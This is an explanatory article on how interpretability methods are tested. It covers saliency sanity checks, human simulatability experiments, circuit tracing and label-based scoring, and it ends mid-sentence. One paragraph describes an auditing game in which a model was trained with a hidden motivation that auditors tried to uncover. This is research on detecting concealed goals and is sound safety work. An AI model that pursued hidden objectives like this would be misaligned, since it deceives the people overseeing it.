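# How interpretability methods for neural networks are tested

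## What interpretability methods produce and why they are hard to judge

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program performs well on its training data. Engineers design the training process but do not write the resulting computation. In almost all cases, they do not understand it either (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). An *interpretability method* is a procedure that produces an account of what a trained network, or a part of it, computes. Developers want such accounts for debugging models and for detecting biases or objectives that ordinary use does not reveal. An account serves these purposes only if it is correct, and researchers have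 proposed tests to check this since the late 2010s.

### One sentence through a language model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds its result to the list at every token position. All the numbers the network computes while processing an input are called its *activations*. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the final token, "is", into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and "Austin" gets the highest probability.

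Layers come in two kinds. An *attention layer* moves information between positions, so that a result from the position of "Dallas" can reach the position of "is", where the model predicts the answer. It consists of several *attention heads* that work in parallel, each drawing on its own pattern of earlier positions. An *MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer* processes the information at each position separately, using many *neurons*, units that each combine their inputs into a single number.

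Researchers usually can't explain a neural network by finding out what each neuron responds to, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions or units in the activations that each stand for one property of the input, such as a reference to Texas. Nobody has a fully satisfactory formal definition of a feature. A *circuit* is a set of network components and connections that together carry out one computation. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) built a research programme on the claims that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits recur across different models.

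In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported a two-step circuit for the Dallas sentence. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the output "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin also operates. To check the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a parallel sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

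### What the methods put out

*Saliency methods* score each part of an input, usually each pixel of an image, by its importance for the output, and display the scores as a heat map. The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂). A popular refinement, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images.

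*Feature visualisation* generates an input image that activates a chosen neuron or layer as strongly as possible. A person then looks at the image and judges what that neuron or layer detects. *Feature Visualization* (2017) presented such images for the layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. These features come without labels, so somebody still has to label them. A *transcoder* has a similar sparse design, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace the layer.

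*Circuit tracing* uses transcoders to map how features affect one another on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all of a model's MLP layers with transcoder features and drew a graph of these effects. Even after automatic pruning, such a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group the nodes by hand to get a diagram as simple as the Dallas one.

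The *logit lens* takes the activations from a middle layer and applies the conversion that the model normally applies only after its last layer. The result ranks the tokens that the model would output if its computation stopped there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the logit lens does not give plausible predictions on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens adds a trained correction before the conversion.

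A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs. If adding it makes the output angrier or more formal, that is some evidence of what the direction represents, but the effect can vary widely between inputs.

Several newer methods produce plain language. In the oldest of these, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that most activate a single neuron or feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. *Activation oracles*, trained and tested in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), are language models that take another model's activations and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and answer the question. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues,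 2026), is a pair of language models. One turns an activation into text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text.

### Convincing accounts that are wrong

Researchers can check an image classifier against labelled photographs, but they usually have nothing similar for checking an account of its inner workings, because nobody knows the true mechanism. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can directly check an NLA's description of an activation, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. For a long time, researchers instead looked at a method's output and judged whether it made sense.

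*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that saliency maps can fail to depend on what a trained network has learned, which is a minimal requirement for explaining it. One test replaced the network's weights with random numbers, block by block from the output down, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. Another trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them with more than 95% accuracy. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so if its maps look like those of a properly trained network, they cannot be explaining the relation between images and labels.

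Plain gradients and GradCAM, a coarser map computed at the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Guided GradCAM combines it with GradCAM, and the maps from both guided methods stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no training data or model. They had presumably seemed convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird".

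In the integrated gradients map for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks of the network had become random. The method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the image shows in the map whatever the gradient is. A person judging by eye would have missed the change in the signs of the scores, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the answer. When the comparison included these signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

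Researchers still use these checks, but they sometimes read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight randomisation check to its own maps, found little similarity between the maps before and after, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. But noise computed from the weights would change too. Failing these checks can rule a method out, but passing them gives little reason to believe it.

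A different problem arises when two explanations fit the same observations. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes the Spanish output masculine, and toy training data in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. "The neuron responds to doctors" and "the neuron responds to men" then fit every example equally well, but only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Telling them apart requires inputs unlike the training data. Sharkey and colleagues describe a real case, an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the example texts came from. They add that the examples that most strongly activate a direction often suggest a plausible meaning for it, even when the direction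 was chosen arbitrarily.

Interventions such as swapping Texas for California are better evidence, but their results need careful interpretation. Circuit tracing produces graphs of the transcoder replacement, which may reach the same output as the original model by different means. In the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues tested, the largest replacement matched the original's top next token on only 50% of prompts, in a set that excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. For each prompt they study, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but the mechanisms may still differ. Some of the agreement between graph and intervention is also automatic because the procedure holds the earlier layers at fixed values, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. They report satisfying insight on about a quarter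 of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present come from those successes.

Fluent text explanations can make false statements sound plausible. Anthropic gives the example of an NLA explanation that mentions the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. That mistake is easy to catch, but an equally false statement about the model's reasoning would not be. Training may not fix this problem. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that under the standard recipe, NLA explanations become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. Explanations can therefore score well on usefulness even as they contain more false statements.

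Activation oracles can also succeed for the wrong reason. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, discuss *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that text, as any reader of the transcript could have done. They also found a test that understated an oracle's ability. On a task of detecting sycophancy, an earlier oracle had 50% accuracy, no better than chance, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Its relative confidence in "Yes" and "No" still separated the two classes well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

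### Levels of evaluation and the terms of the tests

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that evaluation largely rested on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed three levels of evaluation. *Application-grounded* evaluation gives explanations to real users doing a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether they do the task better. It provides the most direct evidence but takes the most time and money. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses no people and scores explanations on a formal proxy for quality, such as how few elements they contain. It takes little time or money, but the score is informative only if earlier experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks explanation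 quality.

Two human-grounded tasks from Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper have become important. In *forward simulation*, a person is given an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person is given an input, the model's output and an explanation, and works out how changing the input would change the output. In their version, the person has to find the change that would produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead showed people an edited input and had them predict the new output, which is easier to run at scale. Both tasks measure *simulatability*, which is how well someone with the explanation can predict what the model does.

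A score on such a task means little without a *baseline*, the result of the same task without the method or with a simpler one. Hase and Bansal's participants, for example, first made predictions after seeing examples without explanations. *Uplift* is the gain over the same setup without the method. A simpler method used as a baseline may be *black-box*, using only a model's inputs and outputs, or *white-box*, also using its weights or activations. *Ablation* means removing a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero, to see what changes.

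The term *model organism* comes from biology. Some researchers use it for a standard network that many groups study, as geneticists study fruit flies. In tests of interpretability methods, it more often means a model trained to have a known unwanted behaviour. Anthropic used one in an *auditing game*, where an investigator has to find the planted behaviour without being told what it is. The model had a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Auditors without access to the training data that implanted this motivation identified it in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in under 3% with other interpretability tools.

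Researchers now rely on three main tests, each of which partly makes up for the lack of known correct explanations. In the first, researchers plant a flaw or a behaviour in a model, and a method succeeds if investigators who have it find or predict what was planted more often than investigators who do not. In the second, called a *substitution test*, researchers replace part of a network with something built only from an explanation of that part. The explanation succeeds to the extent that the network maintains its performance, and ablating the same part provides a natural baseline. In the third, people or language models predict a model's outputs on new inputs, and the explanation succeeds if they predict more accurately with it than without it.

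## Whether people can predict a model's outputs with the tools

Someone who understands how a model works should be able to predict its output on an input they have not seen. Simulatability experiments test whether explanations give people this ability. Researchers can score the predictions without knowing the model's true mechanism, because they only need to compare them with the model's actual outputs. A good score therefore shows only that an explanation was useful for prediction. The explanation may capture a regularity in the outputs and still be wrong about the computation that produces it.

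### How the experiments work

A typical experiment begins with a *learning phase*, in which participants see a set of inputs and the model's output for each one. One group also gets an explanation of each output, while a control group does not. In the *prediction phase*, both groups see new inputs and guess the model's outputs. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' accuracies.

Participants can score well on such a test without understanding the model, and much of the test's design is meant to prevent this. Most obviously, an explanation can reveal the answer. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) describes a bird detector whose explanation highlights the upper half of the image whenever the model detects a bird and the lower half otherwise. Anyone who saw these maps during the prediction phase could get every answer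 right without learning what the model looks for. Many experiments therefore withhold explanations in this phase. In counterfactual simulation, participants may keep the explanation because it concerns the original input, not the edited one.

Participants can also do well by answering the question themselves, since a good model usually gives the correct answer. Hase and Bansal removed this advantage by choosing inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. They also required a prediction for every input, because letting participants skip some would favour explanations that are informative about only a few cases.

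Explanations might also help merely by making people pay more attention. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, controlled for this with an extra group that saw uninformative heat maps, computed from the image without using the model. *PatchLens* (2026) compares two tools for teaching non-experts how language models generate text. Both groups use interactive visualisations, so interactivity cannot explain a difference between them.

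Hase and Bansal tested the same people before and after they saw explanations, which cancels out differences in ability. Colin and colleagues object that people may also improve through practice, so they put each participant in only one group. That design needs more participants, because differences in ability between the groups add noise.

In an invented example, 30 people with a tool and 30 without it each predict 20 outputs. The tool group averages 66% correct and the control group 60%, so the uplift is 6 percentage points. Colin and colleagues instead report a ratio, which here would be 66/60 = 1.10. Individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 12 points, so the standard error of each group's average is 12/√30 ≈ 2.2 points, and that of the difference is √(2.2² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.1. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, giving an uplift of 6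 ± 6.1 points, which just includes zero. With 120 people per group, the interval would shrink to 6 ± 3.0.

Some people are better at the task than others, so several answers from one person carry less information than the same number from different people. The 600 answers in each group therefore shouldn't be treated as 600 independent observations. Doing so gives 6 ± 5.5 points, which looks like a clear effect but understates the uncertainty.

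### Film reviews and income records

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. The participants predicted the outputs of two kinds of neural network. One kind classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal data to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks were right about 81% and 83% of the time. The experiment compared five explanation methods:

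- *LIME* makes many small changes to one input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Participants saw the five words or variables in this formula and their weights.
- *Anchor* searches for a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model almost always gives the same output.
- The *prototype* method uses a network that classifies each input by its similarity to stored examples. It displays the most similar example and the features that contributed most to the match.
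- The *decision boundary* method edits an input step by step until the model's output flips, and displays the steps.
- The *composite* method combines the other four.

In the forward simulation test, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, its true label and the model's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original output. Half of the edits changed the model's answer.

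Without explanations, participants averaged 62.7% on text and 70.7% on tabular data. The table shows the change in percentage points after they received explanations, with 95% confidence intervals. The left two columns and the right two columns split the same responses in different ways.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
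| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on tabular data (p = 0.014) and the prototype method in counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032). Even if no method worked, about one estimate in 20 would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and neither result is significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.0025 for 20 comparisons. However, the intervals are so wide that most of the other results are compatible with a gain of 10 points.

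An explanation can be accurate and still not help people predict a model's output, as one of the film reviews shows. The model rated the review as positive, but switched to negative after an edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and garbled the rest of the sentence. Anchor's rule for the original was that containing "bittersweet" was enough for a positive rating. Such a rule does not tell people which changes would reverse the rating. Once the word was gone, the rule no longer applied and gave no information about the edited version. LIME gave tiny weights to all five of its words, including the three that the edit had changed, so participants had no reason to expect a different answer. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

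Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite method got the highest ratings, although the composite method had no clear effect on accuracy. Hase and Bansal checked whether people who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict correctly with it. On text, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the interval for tabular data was almost the same. These results give no support for using ratings in place of a prediction test, though they do not prove that ratings are uninformative.

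### Why heat maps help with some images

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, analysed data from about 240 for each of three image tasks. Participants went through three rounds, each with five images to learn from and seven new ones to predict. They could look back at the learning images while predicting, because some of Hase and Bansal's participants had struggled to remember what they had learned. The experiment compared six saliency methods against both the uninformative maps and no explanation at all.

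In one task, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last round, people who had seen GradCAM maps correctly predicted 84% of its outputs, compared with 63% for people without explanations. Predictions also improved clearly with *occlusion*, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, and with *SmoothGrad*, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

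The second task used leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients improved accuracy by 11% to 13% relative to the control group. Plain gradients had been among the least useful methods on huskies and wolves, so success on one task does not reliably predict success on another. In the third task, a standard image classifier had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused. None of the methods helped. Accuracy with the uninformative maps was 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 times the control group's on the three tasks, so extra attention does not explain the gains on the first two.

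Colin and colleagues considered several possible reasons for the failure on foxes. One was that the maps might not be faithful to the model. Researchers often measure faithfulness by removing the pixels a map ranks highest and recording how far the model's score falls. Methods that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and possibly less. Another was that the maps might be too complicated. The study estimated their complexity from the size of the compressed image file, and it did not differ enough between tasks to explain the result.

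The similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes better predicted how much the maps helped, and they helped less when the regions looked more alike. A heat map shows people where to look but not which feature of that region matters to the model. If the map highlights the background, people can easily see that it is snow in one picture and grass in another. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, they still do not know whether the model responds to the ears' shape, size or colour. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across only three tasks.

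### Predicting what activates a single unit

People can also try to predict the behaviour of a component instead of the whole model. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with units of GoogLeNet in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Each unit was a *channel*, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image.

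For each unit, the researchers took a photograph that strongly activates it and made two copies. They covered part of each copy with a square patch, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and chose the copy they thought activated it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

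Online participants chose correctly in 67% of trials when given feature visualisations as references, 67% when given ordinary photographs that strongly activate the unit, and 60% when given no references. Supporters of feature visualisation had expected it to do better than photographs, because a synthetic image is supposed to isolate what causes the activation, whereas photographs of dogs' eyes usually show dogs' faces too. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63% without any information about the unit, so most of the participants' success could have come from general guesses about what matters in a picture.

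Accuracy varied greatly between units and tended to be higher when the two patches had very different effects. The fixed patch size also limited how precisely the test could separate possible causes. These are reasons for caution about the exact percentages, but they applied equally to feature visualisations and photographs.

### Changing a verdict instead of predicting it

To predict a model's output, people have to consider everything in the input that affects it. Someone who has learned only a few of the patterns the model relies on may predict poorly and still know something useful. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) therefore added a task in which partial knowledge is enough.

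Their 173 participants worked with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are about 60% accurate at this task, only slightly better than chance, while the models reached 88% to 90%. Participants guessed the model's verdict and then had three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident. They could change the wording, such as replacing "My husband and I" with "We", but not what the review said about the stay. The model's confidence updated as they typed. Participants saw a test review without highlights after every two training reviews with highlighted words.

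None of the explanations clearly improved participants' guesses. For the language model BERT, the control group guessed 57% of verdicts correctly, and the groups that saw explanations guessed 56% to 61% correctly. Explanations did not help even with a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word. Participants who saw these weights guessed 54.5% of its verdicts correctly, compared with 53.1% in the control group.

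The methods did differ in the editing task. The control group, which trained without explanations, reversed BERT's verdict on 12% of the test reviews. Participants who had trained with LIME reversed 8% and those who had trained with integrated gradients 14%, but neither group differed clearly from the control group. Integrated gradients had helped during training, but only while the highlights were visible. Participants did best with explanations from a linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT. They saw its word weights as highlights, along with lists of the 20 words that counted most towards each verdict. They reversed 32% of the verdicts on test reviews, although their guesses were no better than those of the other groups.

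The word lists may have worked because they describe the model's behavior in general, whereas LIME and integrated gradients explain one output at a time. The lists were the most useful explanation in the experiment, even though they describe BERT's mechanism poorly, since BERT does not work by adding up word weights. For the linear model, which does work that way, the benefit in the test phase was small and uncertain. Participants reduced the model's confidence by 2.9 points more than the control group, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, although Arora and colleagues call the gain statistically significant.

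### Participants with relevant experience

Most of these participants were not specialists, and experts might get more out of the same explanations. The weak results so far are unlikely to be due to tasks so easy that they left no room for improvement, since control groups usually scored between 53% and 71%, or a little higher on the leaves, and often had only two answers to choose from.

The evidence on expertise is more limited. In the experiment with covered images, the two lead researchers, who had designed the task and knew the method well, also took the test. They scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, depending on the type of reference image. They reached 69% with feature visualisations, 73% with photographs and 62% with no references. Lack of training or effort can therefore explain only a small part of the general result.

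Im and colleagues recruited 43 people with experience in machine learning. In one task, participants chose which of two models was more likely to classify an image correctly. Both models were supposed to detect trains and buses, but one had learned from mislabelled pictures of cars, vans and trucks. In the other task, participants predicted whether a model would change its answer after part of the image was blurred. Participants saw 32 training examples for each task and answered 12 questions about individual images. Some groups had saliency maps only with the training examples, and others also had them with the questions.

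The researchers also made artificial "oracle" maps, using simple rules designed to help participants as much as possible. In the model selection task, the difference between the two models' oracle maps always revealed the correct answer.

| Condition | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
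| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| GradCAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the first row was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With about six people per condition, the intervals were roughly ± 10 points, so the experiment could have missed a substantial benefit. The failure of the real methods is hard to interpret because even the oracle maps, which reveal the answer, produced no detectable gain. Either people do not know how to read saliency maps, or the experiment was too small to detect the benefit of even a good explanation.

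The participants' written comments suggest that reading the maps was at least part of the problem. People with oracle maps interpreted them in many different ways, despite the simple rules. In the blurring task, 83% of those without explanations mentioned that blurring the image never changed a negative answer from the model, compared with only 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or GradCAM maps. Some of the latter had instead formed elaborate theories about viewing angles or streaks of colour. These results come from very few people, but they are consistent with the maps having distracted some participants from a simple and useful pattern.

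### Experiments with language models

The models in these experiments are much simpler than current language models, which can also write explanations of their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether these self-explanations help people predict GPT-4's outputs. Their results are more relevant to current systems than results for small classifiers, although GPT-4 dates from 2023. Self-explanations are a black-box method because they are part of the model's output.

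The 28 participants saw a yes/no question that required some general knowledge, along with GPT-4's answer, and then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, which was either step-by-step reasoning or a justification written afterwards. They were told to predict GPT-4's answer rather than give their own. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a short reason for each prediction.

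The researchers produced the related questions in seven ways. In three, a language model wrote the new question. The others made more specific changes, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym, changing "all" to "some", adding background facts, or reversing an assumption in the original question.

| Type of related question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
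| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reversed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced word | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth describe this as a consistent improvement, which is too strong for the human results. The overall gain was 2 points, with no change on one type of question and a small loss on another. Each phase had 100 predictions per type. If all answers are treated as independent, the margin on the overall gain is roughly ±5 points, so the data are compatible with either no benefit or a moderate one.

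Meanwhile, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The participants' reasons help explain why confidence and accuracy diverged. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. For example, an explanation that mentioned free school lunches for eligible pupils gave participants a criterion for another question about school lunches. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not discussed, participants often remained unsure. Some explanations contained a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer, which sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction for a wrong one. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from this that the model would call police work dangerous.

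The choice of questions strongly affects what such a test can detect. When only a quantity changed, people already predicted 82% of the answers correctly, often by assuming that the model would repeat itself. When an assumption was reversed, they did worse than guessing and improved only slightly. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended this kind of test to tasks in which a model generates text instead of choosing a label. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), explanations in that study helped more with tasks that depend on skill than with those that depend on knowledge. The same paper notes that studies with people are hard to scale and that researchers now often use language models to make the predictions. In Hong and Roth's experiment, a language model's predictions matched the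 human ones only about 60% of the time.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, showed ordinary users measurements of a language model's activations. Participants wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot. For traits such as empathy or sycophancy, the researchers had taken the model's average activations when it displayed the trait and subtracted its average activations when it displayed the opposite, which gave a direction like those used for steering. The tool measured how far the activations for a user's instructions pointed in each direction and displayed the scores in a circular diagram before the user talked to the chatbot. A control group used a plain chatbot interface.

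Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. But the study checked their answers against the tool's own scores, not an independent record of how the chatbots behaved, so this result does not show that the tool predicts behaviour better than its users do. The diagram increased users' trust but did not change how they revised their instructions. The study did not test whether the diagram helped people predict the chatbot's behaviour more accurately, so its results do not show whether the extra trust was justified.

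### When confidence exceeds understanding

Professionals who work with models can also trust explanations too much. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company and surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Each participant used one of two tools on data about people's incomes. One tool was a *generalised additive model*, which adds up a separate curve for each variable, so a user can see the whole model in a set of plots. The other was SHAP, which explains a more complex model with *Shapley values*. These split the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output into a contribution from each input variable. Neither model was a neural network.

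The researchers had built several common problems into the data. For example, they replaced the recorded age with 38 for 10% of the people with high incomes, which made the predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 data scientists noticed something wrong. Another saw the jump, could not explain it, and still concluded that it "makes sense" because the plot showed it. On average, participants found 2.5 of six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Several said they trusted the tools partly because the tools were popular or publicly available.

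In the survey, some participants saw plots with rearranged labels that made the least important variables appear the most important. They had less confidence in the model than participants who saw correct plots, but they considered the explanations just as reasonable and the model just as ready for use. Depending on the type of plot, only 1.9% to 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the importance-score axis represented.

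People who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. This supports part of the objection about untrained participants, because experience seems to help people read a tool's output and make them more sceptical of it. But Kaur and colleagues did not ask participants to predict a model's outputs, and even the most experienced sometimes missed obvious problems.

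*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) measured how people's estimates of their own understanding of a model change when they have to use that understanding. The 40 supervised and 107 online participants, most of whom had little practical knowledge of AI, studied a model that predicts whether a borrower will miss a loan payment. A coloured table showed the Shapley values for 16 loan applications at a time. These values are how much each detail of an application raised or lowered the predicted risk, starting from the average of 32%. In one application, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also enter an imaginary borrower's details and see the model's prediction.

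Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. The online group's average rating rose from 4.33, after seeing predictions without explanations, to 4.75, after exploring the Shapley values. Participants then wrote down how they thought the model worked and answered eight questions about its predictions. The online group averaged 2.66 correct answers and the supervised group 2.85, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Everybody had seen explanations by then, so these scores don't measure how much the explanations contributed.

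Answering the questions barely affected the online participants' ratings, which were 4.63 after the test. The ratings fell only when the participants saw which predictions they had got wrong. They dropped to 3.64, lower than before the participants had seen any explanations.

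## Checking descriptions against human labels and known functions

People can predict a model's outputs without knowing how it works, so some tests instead compare a method's description of a component with an answer key. In some, people create the key by labelling images or describing the component themselves. In others, researchers build the function themselves, so they already know its correct description.

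### Scoring a channel against labelled pixels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested whether single channels of image classifiers correspond to concepts that people have words for. The reference labels came from Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

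The researchers ran every image through the network and recorded each channel's *activation map*, the grid of its activations at different places in the image. For each channel, they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations across the dataset exceeded. They then enlarged the maps to the size of the images and marked the pixels above the threshold. If M is the set of marked pixels and L the set of pixels labelled with a concept, the channel's score for that concept is the *intersection over union* (IoU):

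IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Both counts covered the whole dataset except images with no labels of the relevant kind. A channel counted as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score was above 0.04.

Suppose a dataset has a million pixels and a channel is active on 5,000 of them. The label "lamp" covers 8,000 pixels, of which 2,000 are active. The union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 2,000 = 11,000 pixels, so "lamp" scores 2,000/11,000 ≈ 0.18. The other 3,000 active pixels show ceilings, and the label "ceiling" covers 200,000 pixels. "Ceiling" fits more of the active area than "lamp" does, but it scores only 3,000/202,000 ≈ 0.015. A channel active only on ceilings would still score only 5,000/200,000 = 0.025. Since the threshold fixes the active area at about 0.5% of the pixels, a concept that covers more than about an eighth of the pixels can rarely qualify.

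Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels. Raters saw 15 images that strongly activated a channel, with the active regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. The comparison covered only channels with a human-written label that raters had already accepted. In the last convolutional layer, a second group of raters accepted 91% of these human labels, and raters accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%. The researchers attribute the 37% figure to Broden, which has few colours and textures that suit such early channels.

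The overlap score separates real channels from arbitrary directions, even though people often see a plausible meaning in the latter. When the researchers replaced the 256 channels of one layer with random mixtures of those channels that preserved all the information, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

### Comparing descriptions with what people wrote

Network Dissection can only choose from a fixed list of labels. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which writes its own descriptions. To train and test it, the researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a short qualification test. Each worker saw the 15 images that most activated a neuron, with the active regions highlighted, and summarised in one sentence what the regions showed. Three workers described each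 of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks.

The researchers compared descriptions using BERTScore, which matches words with similar meanings and is 1 for identical texts. Average agreement between annotators was only 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network. Different wordings probably explain part of the low agreement, but people also chose different levels of detail. For example, the human description of a neuron that responds specifically to text on screens was just "text".

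To avoid such generic answers, MILAN selects the description d with the highest value of

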